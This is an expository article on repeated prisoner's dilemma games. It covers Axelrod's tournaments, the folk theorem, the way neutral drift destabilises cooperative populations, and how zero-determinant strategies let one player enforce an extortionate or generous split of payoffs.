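# Fairness or extortion: what sophisticated learning agents settle on in repeated games

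## Repeated games, and what fairness and extortion mean in them

In a repeated game, the same parties face the same choice repeatedly, and each can base its next move on what the other has done so far. Examples include two firms that set prices every month, two legislators who trade votes for a decade, and two programs that bid for the same resource every second. Economists, biologists and computer scientists use such games to study when self-interested parties will cooperate without being forced to, and on whose terms. One answer, famous well outside game theory, is that the parties learn over time to be nice, to retaliate when crossed, and to forgive. That answer rests mainly on one game and on two computer tournaments from around 1980.

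### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get the credit for the prisoner's dilemma. In 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns the reward R; if both defect, each earns the punishment P. If only one defects, that player earns the temptation T and the other gets the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, and the usual values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

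Defecting scores more whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Repeated versions also require 2R > T + S, so that the players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. With these numbers, taking turns averages 2.5 a round for each player, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

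Biologists often prefer a special case, the donation game. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by a larger amount b, while defecting changes neither. The four payoffs are therefore T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c.

Repetition changes the game only if nobody knows which round is the last. If the players know, both defect in the last round because no later round can punish them. They then defect in the round before, since their choices there can't change what happens in the last, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists therefore assume a continuation probability δ, the chance after each round that another follows. A game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so ten rounds when δ is 0.9. The same arithmetic applies to a game that never ends but in which players value each round only δ times as much as the one before.

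A strategy for the repeated game could use the whole history, but much of the research looks at memory-one strategies, which use only the last round. Apart from its opening move, a memory-one strategy consists of four numbers, the probabilities of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) lists them in the order CC, CD, DC, DD, with the player's own last move first. Five memory-one strategies come up often.

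| Strategy | (CC, CD, DC, DD) | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | (1, 1, 1, 1) | Cooperate whatever happens |
| Always-defect | (0, 0, 0, 0) | Defect whatever happens |
| Tit-for-tat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | Open with cooperation, then copy the other's last move |
| Generous tit-for-tat | (1, q, 1, q) | As tit-for-tat, but let a defection pass with chance q |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | (1, 0, 0, 1) | Repeat the last move if it earned T or R, otherwise change it |

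The last two strategies, generous tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift, are included because players make mistakes. When two tit-for-tat players meet and one defects by accident, they take turns retaliating until another accident stops the cycle. Over a long game with any small error rate, their average payoff falls from 3 to 2.25, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins. Generous tit-for-tat breaks the cycle by sometimes ignoring a defection. In the donation game, Baek and colleagues set its q at 1 − c/b. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the general formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one third (the entry prints 25 percent, which does not follow from the formula). Forgiving more often than this would start to reward less generous players. When two win-stay-lose-shift players meet and one defects by accident, both defect in the next round, get a low payoff,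 and switch back to cooperation. The strategy does badly against an unconditional defector because it tries to cooperate every other round.

### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod wanted practical advice on how to play the repeated game, and existing theory offered little. He recruited mostly game theorists to submit programs to a tournament, which he reported in 1980 in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each of the fourteen entries played a 200-round match against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The simplest entry, tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, had the highest average score. Axelrod published the results and invited entries to a second tournament, which drew 62 from six countries. The players no longer knew how long a match would last. Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat again, and it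 won.

Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, drew four pieces of advice from the results: don't be envious, don't be the first to defect, reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and don't be too clever. Programs that were never the first to defect, which this literature calls nice, did much better than the rest. In the first tournament, the top eight programs were all nice and none of the bottom seven were. In the second, fourteen of the top fifteen were nice, but only one of the bottom fifteen was. Programs that probed for weakness fared poorly because too many of their opponents retaliated. One of them, Tester, defected on the first move to test its opponent's response. Another, Tranquilizer, built up cooperation with its partner for one or two dozen moves before trying a defection.

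Axelrod concluded that the right amount of forgiveness depends on the other programs in the tournament. A program that retaliates only after two defections in a row would have won the first tournament had anyone entered it. When someone entered it in the second, it finished outside the top third because other programs were able to exploit its leniency. Axelrod also noticed that a program could win the tournament without outscoring any of its opponents. Tit-for-tat never outscored the player across from it, because it never defects more often than its partner does. It had the highest total because it achieved good results for both sides with many different opponents.

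In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran code for Axelrod's second tournament running again and replayed it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 percent of the reruns. An adaptive relative of it by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original, won 31 percent, so chance could easily have made a different strategy famous. The result may also have depended on who entered. The programs cooperated in 75 percent of moves, an unusually high rate, partly because many entrants had read about the first tournament and designed their programs to cooperate with tit-for-tat.

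Tit-for-tat does worse in tougher tournaments. When Knight and colleagues flipped one move in a hundred at random, it fell below Borufsen's program, which came only tenth. In a field of 272 strategies without such errors, the top places went mostly to strategies produced by machine training rather than human design, and tit-for-tat missed the top sixteen. The winners cooperated with one another and took advantage of weaker opponents. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, a summary of a study of 195 strategies, describes successful play as nice and reciprocal but also clever and slightly envious. The last two traits contradict two of Axelrod's four lessons. No collection of programs is a neutral sample, though, because people who contribute to a public library of strategies are often trying to beat the ones already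 in it.

Axelrod stated the claim more carefully than most retellings do. Looking back in *Citation Classic Commentary* (1992), he wrote that "cooperation based upon reciprocity can emerge and prove stable", provided that the "shadow of the future" is long enough. We can work out how long it must be with a little algebra.

### When tit-for-tat holds, and what else does

Suppose one player uses tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. The other player then faces only two situations, because tit-for-tat is about to either cooperate or defect. There is a best reply that makes the same choice each time the same situation comes up, so only three plans need to be compared: always cooperate, always defect, or alternate between the two, starting with a defection.

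Steady cooperation earns 3 in every round, for a total of 3/(1 − δ). Constant defection earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

Alternating earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, a total of 5/(1 − δ²). Cooperation does at least as well when

3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, that is, when δ ≥ 2/3.

So alternating is the harder test. At δ = 0.6, constant defection against tit-for-tat earns 6.5, cooperation earns 7.5, and alternating earns about 7.8. Once δ reaches 2/3, no strategy does better against tit-for-tat than cooperating, so two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium. In general, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P) for constant defection and (T − R)/(R − S) for alternating. Axelrod's second tournament drew its match lengths using a 0.00346 chance of stopping per move, which puts δ above 0.996, so each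 move counted almost as much as the one before it.

But two players who always defect are also in a Nash equilibrium, at every value of δ. Against someone who will defect regardless, cooperating lowers a player's payoff for that round from 1 to 0. García and van Veelen (2018) point out in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that the repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, ranging from full cooperation to none.

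The general result is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give the classical version and add stronger ones. The theorem covers any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than the worst the other can hold them to. If the players are patient enough, some Nash equilibrium yields exactly that pair. In the proof, the players follow a plan that produces the chosen payoffs. If one departs from it, the other switches permanently to the harshest punishment available, and a patient player will not accept that for a one-time gain. In the prisoner's dilemma the harshest punishment is to defect, which holds the other player to P. Mutual defection is itself an equilibrium, so no further threat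 is needed to make the players carry out the punishment.

The proof also covers unfair plans. Suppose player A defects in odd rounds and cooperates in even ones, player B always cooperates, and any departure from this plan triggers mutual defection forever. A averages 4 per round and B averages 1.5. B is most tempted to deviate in an even round, when defecting would give B 5 instead of 3. From that round on, following the plan is worth 3/(1 − δ²) to B, and deviating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Following the plan is better for B once δ exceeds roughly 0.84, and A's temptations are weaker than B's. A sufficiently patient B therefore accepts well under half of what A earns, because mutual defection would give B only 1 per round.

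This is a problem for the optimistic claim, because the patience that makes even-handed cooperation possible also makes lopsided bargains possible, though they require slightly more of it, and patience does not rule out permanent hostility. We cannot use equilibrium analysis alone to predict which of these outcomes players will reach. The explanation has to come from evolution, learning, or one player's ability to commit to a course of action and make the other adapt.

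### Fairness, efficiency, cooperation and generosity

Here, an outcome is fair when both players gain equally over P. Gains are measured from P because either player can secure at least that much by always defecting. Fairness alone is a poor test of how well a pair has done. If two players both cooperate in half the rounds and both defect in the other half, they average 2 each. This is fair because each gains 1 over P, but both could have averaged 3 by always cooperating. Permanent mutual defection is also fair, since neither player gains anything over P.

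An outcome is efficient if neither player could have more without the other having less. Steady mutual cooperation is both fair and efficient. The bargain that gives A 4 and B 1.5 is also efficient, because B could get more only if A got less, but it is unfair, because A gains 3 over P and B gains 0.5.

How often players cooperate does not determine their payoffs or whether those payoffs are fair. Players who take turns exploiting each other cooperate half the time and average 2.5, but the pair that averages 2 also cooperates half the time. An unconditional cooperator who meets an unconditional defector cooperates in every round and gets 0. We therefore cannot tell from a high cooperation rate which players are doing well.

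A generous strategy cooperates fully with cooperators and bears the larger share of the loss when the players fall short of mutual cooperation. For example, when generous tit-for-tat, which forgives a third of defections, plays a long game against constant defection, it averages about 0.67 and the defector about 2.33. Both could have had 3 by cooperating, so the generous player has lost 2.33 and the defector 0.67. Plain tit-for-tat would score almost the same as the defector, since both would settle at 1.

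### What extortion is

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player acting alone can enforce a straight-line relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, using what they called zero-determinant strategies. Extortionate strategies are a special case. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) defines them as strategies that keep the user's gain over P at χ times the other player's, where the extortion factor χ is greater than 1.

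*Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) gives an example with χ = 3, the memory-one strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). Against a partner who always cooperates, it cooperates in seven rounds out of eleven. Its user averages about 3.73 and the partner about 1.91, which are gains of 2.73 and 0.91 over the mutual-defection payoff of 1. If the partner always defects, play settles into mutual defection and both get 1. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) describes the partner's choice as either giving in by cooperating and taking the smaller share, or refusing and leaving both worse off.

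People use the word "extortion" loosely for several things that differ from this.

A player who always defects, regardless of what the partner does, gets 5 from a full cooperator, far more than the extortioner's 3.73. But this gives the partner no reason to keep cooperating, because the partner's payoff falls from 1 toward 0 as they cooperate more. Under extortion, the partner's payoff rises with the extortioner's, though more slowly, and the partner does best by cooperating fully.

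Outright exploitation pushes the other player's payoff below P, as when a defector holds a steady cooperator at 0. A victim who notices can get back to 1 by defecting, so no equilibrium keeps a player below P. Extortion cannot push its target below P, because the fixed ratio would then put the extortioner below P as well. Their payoffs would add up to less than 2 per round, which is impossible in this game.

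Extortion in this technical sense requires no spoken threat or other message. Axelrod's version of the game gives players no way to make enforceable threats. Suppose one player announces that it will defect forever unless allowed to exploit every second round, but then plays tit-for-tat. If its partner ignores the announcement and cooperates, both players get 3. The χ = 3 strategy works without any announcement, and the partner may learn the terms only by watching how its own payoff changes.

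### What the optimistic claim assumes

People often claim that parties who deal with each other repeatedly learn to be nice, retaliatory and forgiving. This claim combines five premises. Any of them could fail while the others hold, so we test each one separately below.

1. **Cooperation is sustainable.** Self-interested players can keep up mutual cooperation if the game is likely enough to continue. The algebra above supports this for tit-for-tat, in a world without mistakes.
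2. **Once established, it persists.** A population that has come to cooperate stays cooperative as new strategies appear in it.
3. **Unilateral exploitation does not pay.** A player who holds out for more than an even share ends up with less, as Tester and Tranquilizer did.
4. **Selection favours niceness.** When successful strategies spread and unsuccessful ones die out, nice ones take over. Axelrod simulated further rounds of his second tournament on this principle, and the one program in the top fifteen that was not nice did well only until the weak programs it fed on had disappeared.
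5. **Learners find their way there.** Agents that adjust their behaviour by experience arrive at fair cooperation without anyone steering them. Axelrod's own results already cast some doubt on this. Programs that tried to maximize their score while treating the other player as a fixed part of the environment often got stuck in mutual defection, because they took no account of how their own moves would change the other's.

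## Neutral drift and why no cooperative strategy is permanently stable

Two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium when the game is likely enough to continue, but a population of tit-for-tat players can still change. Some changes of strategy do not lower a player's payoff, so selection does not stop them. If enough of these changes build up, the population can become open to a strategy that would have failed against it before.

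### Three kinds of stability

Evolutionary game theorists usually model a large population whose members meet at random and play the repeated game. Strategies that earn more become more common, either because their users have more offspring or because other players copy them. Occasionally a mutant appears, a player with a different strategy. Let Π(A, B) be the average payoff per round to a player using strategy A against one using B.

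A rare mutant T in a population of S players mostly meets S, so we first compare Π(T, S) with Π(S, S). If these are equal, the occasional meetings with other mutants determine which strategy does better.

- S is **evolutionarily stable** if, for every other strategy T, either Π(S, S) > Π(T, S), or the two are equal and Π(S, T) > Π(T, T). Every mutant loses ground.
- S is **neutrally stable** if the last inequality may also be an equality. No mutant gains ground, but some may do exactly as well as S.
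- S is **robust against indirect invasions** if it is neutrally stable and no series of neutral mutants can give a further mutant an advantage.

Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein pointed out in 1984 that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has no evolutionarily stable strategy. A strategy is a full set of instructions, and if players never make mistakes, two players who follow the same strategy leave most of its instructions unused. Two tit-for-tat players, for example, never defect, so they never use the instruction to retaliate. A mutant without that instruction therefore earns exactly what everyone else earns.

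Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum showed in 1987 that a neutral mutant can gain an advantage when other rare strategies are present. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, is a neutral mutant among tit-for-tat players. Suppose mutation also keeps supplying a few players of suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection and then copies the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat take turns defecting against each other for the whole game. Tit-for-two-tats ignores the opening defection, so it and suspicious tit-for-tat cooperate from the second round on. Tit-for-two-tats therefore earns more than tit-for-tat and spreads.

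Many strategies, however, are neutrally stable. Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak showed in 1995 that such strategies exist at levels of cooperation from none to full. But some neutral mutants are harmless and others are dangerous, and neutral stability does not distinguish them. Van Veelen's *Robustness against indirect invasions* (2012) introduced the third concept to do so. When the game is likely enough to continue, no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma meets it either.

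### From tit-for-tat to defection

The standard example needs only tit-for-tat, always-cooperate and always-defect. The payoffs are R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, and δ = 0.75, so a game lasts four rounds on average. A defector who meets tit-for-tat earns 4 in the first round and 1 in every later one. The first round carries a quarter of the weight, so the average payoff is 4 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 1.75. The lecture slides *Good and Evil* give the general form, 4 − 3δ. The other payoffs follow in the same way.

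| Payoff to | against tit-for-tat | against always-cooperate | against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Always-cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Always-defect | 1.75 | 4 | 1 |

In a population of tit-for-tat players, a lone defector earns 1.75 while everyone else earns 3, so defection cannot spread. But an always-cooperate player also earns 3, so that strategy's share of the population can rise or fall by chance alone, which is called neutral drift. In a population of 1,024, a single always-cooperate mutant has roughly one chance in 570 of spreading to five ninths of the population before it dies out. Over enough time, it is close to certain that one such mutant will spread that far.

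Five ninths matters because of what a defector then earns. If always-cooperate makes up a share x of the population and tit-for-tat the rest, a rare defector averages

1.75(1 − x) + 4x = 1.75 + 2.25x,

which exceeds 3 when x > 5/9. Always-defect could not invade tit-for-tat directly, but it can do so once enough players have stopped retaliating.

Defectors can spread once always-cooperate exceeds five ninths of the population, but they do not necessarily take over. Tit-for-tat earns more against them than always-cooperate does, because each defector can exploit it only once. As a result, always-cooperate becomes rarer, leaving defectors fewer players to exploit repeatedly. In the replicator equation, a standard model of this process, a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff advantage over the average. If a few defectors enter a population with 60 percent always-cooperate, they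 multiply briefly and then die out, leaving the two cooperative strategies about evenly split. They take over only if tit-for-tat has fallen below one sixth of the population before they enter. A small invasion can therefore protect cooperation by reducing the share of players who never retaliate.

### From defection back to cooperation

A population of defectors is vulnerable in the same way. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects first and then copies its opponent's previous move, so among defectors it always defects and earns 1 like everyone else. It can therefore spread by drift.

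*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* pairs suspicious tit-for-tat with cooperate-tit-for-tat, which always cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies the other player. Against a constant defector, cooperate-tit-for-tat loses two rounds and averages about 0.56, less than the 1 that defectors earn among themselves. Against suspicious tit-for-tat, it loses only the first round, after which both players cooperate, and it averages 2.25. It therefore spreads once suspicious tit-for-tat makes up more than 7/27 (about 26 percent) of the population.

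With these payoffs, cooperate-tit-for-tat does not completely replace suspicious tit-for-tat. Suspicious tit-for-tat's opening defection goes unpunished, so it earns 3.25 against cooperate-tit-for-tat. The population settles at five sixths cooperate-tit-for-tat and one sixth suspicious tit-for-tat, but the average payoff still rises from 1 to nearly 2.9.

### The general theorem

Van Veelen (2007), in *Evolution of Strategies in Repeated Games with Discounting*, first stated that such paths exist for every equilibrium, and that they generally lead both to more and to less cooperation. García and van Veelen published the full theorem in *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016). In repeated games where individual and collective interests conflict and the continuation probability is high enough, some neutral mutant can drift into any equilibrium and give a different mutant an advantage. This includes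 equilibria in which a population mixes a finite number of strategies.

Neutral drift can open a path to less cooperation from any equilibrium strategy S that cooperates at least some of the time with a copy of itself. Consider a strategy T that plays the same sequence of moves S plays against its copy, no matter what the other player does. S and T are indistinguishable when they play each other or themselves, so T is neutral. But T never punishes defection, so always-defect earns more against T than T earns against itself. If drift makes T common enough, always-defect can invade. *In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and Garcia, 2012) uses a construction of this kind.

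The path to more cooperation starts with a neutral mutant that is more willing to cooperate than S, rather than one that fails to punish. If its opponent unexpectedly cooperates, this mutant cooperates from then on, whereas S would keep defecting. A further mutant can then make that cooperative move. It gives up some payoff in one round and recovers it in later ones, which is worthwhile only if the game is likely enough to continue.

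The theorem shows that a path exists out of every equilibrium, but the mutants needed to follow it might almost never appear in the right order. García and van Veelen used simulations to check whether they do.

### What the simulations found

In the simulations, each strategy is a finite automaton, a simple machine with a finite number of internal states. Each state has a move and a rule for which state comes next after each move by the other player. Tit-for-tat needs two states, and always-defect needs one. There is no upper limit on the number of states, and such machines can approximate any deterministic strategy as closely as one likes.

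Every run began with a population of defectors. In each generation, the players paired off at random, played a game of random length with the payoffs used above, and left offspring in proportion to what they earned. A mutation could add a state, delete one, change a move or redirect a transition. The mutation rate was 0.0001 per player, so a mutant appeared about once every twenty generations in a population of 512 and once every ten in a population of 1,024. Populations of both sizes went through repeated cycles of cooperation and defection.

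García and van Veelen also wrote an algorithm that finds the best reply to any automaton, which let them check whether the common strategies were equilibria. In large populations, nearly all were. When counting exits from an equilibrium, they ignored mutants that never rose above a tenth of the population. They classed an exit as an indirect invasion if neutral mutants spread first and a mutant with an advantage followed. In their 2016 article, indirect invasions accounted for more than 80 percent of exits in populations above 500, and up to 100 percent in populations of 1,000. The other exits began with mutants that spread by luck despite a disadvantage, which happens less often in larger populations.

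### Mistakes can remove the neutral mutants

The argument so far depends on situations that never arise. If players sometimes make the wrong move by accident, every sequence of moves occurs now and then, so a missing instruction to retaliate eventually affects payoffs.

This makes matters worse for tit-for-tat. *Stabilizing unconditional cooperation* (Pal, Lambert and Nowak, 2025) tabulates payoffs for very long games with rare errors. With the payoffs used here, its formulas give two tit-for-tat players an average of only 2 each, while an always-cooperate player earns 3 against tit-for-tat. Always-cooperate therefore has a direct advantage and no longer needs neutral drift to spread.

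Win-stay-lose-shift resists drift much better. Two players who use it still average 3. But if it accidentally defects against always-cooperate and goes unpunished, it keeps defecting until another accident makes it cooperate again. Always-cooperate therefore earns only 1.5 against it, and always-defect earns 2.5. Both earn less than the 3 that win-stay-lose-shift earns against itself, so neither can drift into the population.

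Whether errors can make cooperation evolutionarily stable also depends on what the players see. *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) reviews results for games in which each player observes the other's moves imperfectly. Some cooperative strategies are evolutionarily stable if both players receive nearly the same signals, mistakes included. Stability is much harder to get when each player misreads the other independently, because they may disagree about who defected first. In the most common cooperative equilibria for this case, each player's plan is a best reply whatever the other has seen. Heller showed that these equilibria are not evolutionarily stable in the prisoner's dilemma. Mutants that defect whenever defection is one of the best replies can displace them, and always-defect, which is evolutionarily stable here, can then displace those mutants. Heller left open whether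 cooperation could be stable in some other way under these conditions.

Strict stability also gives less protection in a finite population than in an infinite one. When errors are very rare, a strategy that differs only in its response to errors has a tiny disadvantage that chance can easily outweigh. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated players whose chance of making each move was never below 1 in 10,000. Cooperative populations still collapsed, typically because drift made the reciprocators too lenient.

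### When complicated strategies cost more

Tit-for-tat has to keep track of what the other player did, unlike always-cooperate. If keeping track lowers a player's payoff even slightly, always-cooperate has an advantage in a population of tit-for-tat players. Van Veelen and Garcia modelled this by subtracting a small amount k from a player's payoff for every state in its automaton.

If each additional state lowers a strategy's payoff even slightly, the set of possible equilibria changes. A punishment that two players never use on each other now lowers their payoffs without any benefit, so an equilibrium strategy must use all its states when it plays a copy of itself. Van Veelen and Garcia proved that any neutrally stable strategy must therefore open with a defection. One example defects for a set number of rounds, then cooperates, and restarts if the other player defects. Two copies of it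 go through the punishment rounds at the start, so they use every state. These strategies can still be invaded indirectly, and the only evolutionarily stable strategy is always-defect, which has a single state.

How strongly this argument favors defection depends on the size of the cost. In the simulations, average cooperation rose as the cost per state fell from 0.1 to 0.001, approaching the level found with no cost. When the cost is that low, a defector with one unnecessary state is so close to neutral that drift can still carry it through the population and open a path to cooperation. At a given cost, cooperation is harder to restore in a larger population because selection acts on smaller differences in payoff, which weakens the effect of drift.

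### When players tend to meet their own kind

The theorem assumes random matching, but in many real populations relatives live close together or like-minded players seek each other out. Suppose a player meets someone with the same strategy with probability α and a random member of the population otherwise.

In the example above, a rare tit-for-tat player among defectors then averages 3α + 0.75(1 − α). This exceeds the defectors' 1 when α is greater than 1/9, so cooperation can return without waiting for suspicious tit-for-tat to drift in. It also becomes harder for defection to spread. At α = 0.2, defectors gain only once always-cooperate exceeds seven ninths of the population, up from five ninths. When α exceeds 1/3, defectors cannot gain even if nobody retaliates, because they meet each other too often.

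*Good and Evil* combines repetition and population structure in the same way and divides the possible combinations into regions ranging from no cooperation to full cooperation. The instability is therefore a feature of well-mixed populations, and moderate sorting can remove the part that threatens cooperation.

### How much of the time populations cooperate

A population could repeatedly lose cooperation and still cooperate most of the time if it rebuilt cooperation quickly. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak found something like this in 2005 with always-defect, always-cooperate and a tit-for-tat that carried a small payoff penalty. According to *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015), their population cycled through the three strategies but spent nearly all its time near tit-for-tat. Van Veelen and Garcia caution that if the penalty stays fixed while the population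 grows, the step from defection to tit-for-tat becomes so unlikely that the population spends most of its time defecting.

The mutation rate also makes a large difference. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, simulated 100 players who could use always-defect, always-cooperate or a generous tit-for-tat that forgives a tenth of defections. Cooperating cost a player 70 percent of the benefit it gave the other player. At mutation rates below about 0.4 percent, almost everyone defected almost all the time. At rates between about 2.5 and 6 percent, players cooperated about 90 percent of the time. Frequent mutation helps generous tit-for-tat become common enough to outcompete defectors. It also keeps a few defectors in the population, so players who retaliate earn more than players who don't, and always-cooperate cannot spread by drift. The same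 effect stopped the small invasion in the worked example, but here it operates all the time.

Nowak (2026) found that larger populations strengthen the effect. With 1,000 players and strong selection, the population spent nearly all its time cooperating at mutation rates between 0.5 and 5 percent, but more time defecting than cooperating at rates below 0.01 percent. García and van Veelen's rate of 0.01 percent is at the edge of the range where defection was more common, although they used different strategies and a different selection process. Their cycles may therefore understate cooperation in populations that try new strategies more often. According to Tkadlec and colleagues, experiments suggest that people do so often.

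Nowak's result depends on the mutation rate and on which new strategies appear. In a population of 100, more mutation shortened cooperative periods. Many of the new strategies also had to cooperate or defect with near certainty, and cooperation fell sharply when Nowak drew the response probabilities evenly from the whole range.

When mutation is frequent, a community of strategies often survives rather than a single strategy. *Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods* (2014) describes the winners in its simulations as groups of strategies that sustain one another by mutating into each other. Cooperation can then persist in a population even though no cooperative strategy in it is stable.

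### Would cleverer players escape the problem?

García and van Veelen argue that cognition may do little to stop the cycles. Their theorem places no limit on how a strategy uses the history of play, and even covers strategies that no computer could run. However sophisticated a cooperative strategy S is, there is a strategy T that behaves identically among S players but fails to punish an unexpected defection.

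A clever player might try to expose T by testing its partners with an occasional defection, but this fails if the tests follow a fixed schedule. Two S players would test each other on that schedule and respond as expected, and a neutral mutant could respond correctly to the scheduled tests while ignoring defections at any other time. Unpredictable tests are more promising because, like accidental errors, they ensure that every instruction is sometimes used. However, they also lower the tester's payoff whenever the partner is honest.

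The argument is convincing for players who know only the history of their game. It does not cover players who can inspect each other's instructions, choose their partners or agree on a plan beforehand. García and van Veelen acknowledge that intelligence may affect how players come up with new strategies. Pal and colleagues give an idea of how much the conclusion could change. In their model, always-cooperate players switch to a retaliating strategy only when the number of defectors passes a threshold, which lets a population repel an invasion and return to unconditional cooperation.

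The results carry over most directly to players who learn by imitation. In the model of Tkadlec and colleagues, a player compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen role model and is more likely to copy a role model that earns more. "Mutation" means trying a strategy at random. A population that learns this way can drift into leniency just as a breeding population can.

Neutral drift is a looser analogy for a single agent that learns from its own payoffs. If its partner never defects, the agent gets no feedback on how it would respond to a defection, so it isn't rewarded for keeping the ability to retaliate. But that alone doesn't make its behaviour drift, because a learner that updates only the responses it has just used would keep its unused threat indefinitely. The threat fades only if something else changes it, such as random noise in learning or training on other situations that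 also affects this response. Many learners also try random moves on purpose, which act like execution errors and give the partner a reason to keep its own ability to retaliate.

Simulations of learning that stop once behaviour has settled cannot show whether a cooperative strategy is permanently stable. In *Learning with repeated-game strategies*, Christos Ioannou and Julian Romero simulated players who learn which whole strategies to use, with a model that had matched human behaviour fairly well. In the prisoner's dilemma, the most frequent result was grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. As long as two grim-trigger players both cooperate, neither carries out the threat, so they would earn exactly the same with a strategy of always cooperating.

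## How one player can enforce an extortionate or a generous split

Drift is a problem for populations, but a single player facing a single partner can choose a strategy and keep to it. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that this gives the player a simple way to insist on an unfair share, contrary to what game theorists had generally assumed.

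### Four outcomes and their long-run shares

The players are X and Y, and X's move comes first in each outcome, so CD means X cooperated and Y defected. X cooperates with probability p1, p2, p3 or p4 after CC, CD, DC or DD, respectively. Y's probabilities, q1 to q4, follow the same order but with Y's move first, so Y uses q3 after CD, having just defected against a cooperator.

The last outcome fixes the chances of the next one. After CC, both players cooperate again with probability p1q1, X alone cooperates with probability p1(1 − q1), and so on. Mathematicians call such a process, in which the next step depends only on the present state, a Markov chain. Over a long game the four outcomes normally settle into fixed shares of the rounds, v1 to v4. These shares have to reproduce themselves from one round to the next, which gives one equation for each outcome. The equation for CC is

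v1 = p1q1·v1 + p2q3·v2 + p3q2·v3 + p4q4·v4.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the long-run scores are then

sX = 3v1 + 0v2 + 5v3 + 1v4 and sY = 3v1 + 5v2 + 0v3 + 1v4.

### The column that X controls

Solving these equations directly gives long formulas that mix all eight probabilities. Press and Dyson instead used a determinant, a number calculated from a square grid by adding and subtracting products of its entries. If we assign any four numbers f1 to f4 to the outcomes, the long-run average of those numbers is D(f)/D(1), where D(f) is the determinant of the grid below and D(1) is the same determinant with every entry in the last column set to 1.

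| Last outcome | Mixed column | X's column | Y's column | Chosen numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | p1q1 − 1 | p1 − 1 | q1 − 1 | f1 |
| CD | p2q3 | p2 − 1 | q3 | f2 |
| DC | p3q2 | p3 | q2 − 1 | f3 |
| DD | p4q4 | p4 | q4 | f4 |

X alone sets the second column, and Y alone sets the third. A determinant is zero whenever one column is a multiple of another. So X picks three numbers α, β and γ, and works out α × (X's payoff) + β × (Y's payoff) + γ for each of the four outcomes. If X can choose probabilities that make its own column equal to these four numbers, D(f) is zero whatever Y does, and the long-run scores must satisfy

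α·sX + β·sY + γ = 0.

This is the equation of a straight line. Y's behaviour decides where on the line the two scores end up, but Y can't move them off it. The name "zero-determinant strategy" comes from this step.

Ueda (2020), in *Memory-two zero-determinant strategies in repeated games*, uses a shorter argument, known as Akin's lemma, that needs no determinants. In a long game, X's rate of cooperation is the same whether we count from the first round or the second. The share of rounds in which X cooperates is v1 + v2, and the share in which X cooperates in the following round is p1v1 + p2v2 + p3v3 + p4v4. Setting the two equal gives

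(p1 − 1)v1 + (p2 − 1)v2 + p3v3 + p4v4 = 0.

The numbers in X's column therefore always average to zero. If X has matched them to a combination of the payoffs, that combination also averages to zero, whatever strategy Y uses.

### What X can and cannot fix

Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so X cannot enforce every line. Ueda (2023), in *On the implementation of zero-determinant strategies in repeated games*, gives a test for what X can enforce. Let B be any quantity that depends on the outcome of a round. X can hold B's average at zero if and only if, whatever Y does, one of X's moves makes B zero or more and another makes it zero or less. Ueda compares the method to feedback control, because X shifts toward whichever move pushes B back toward zero.

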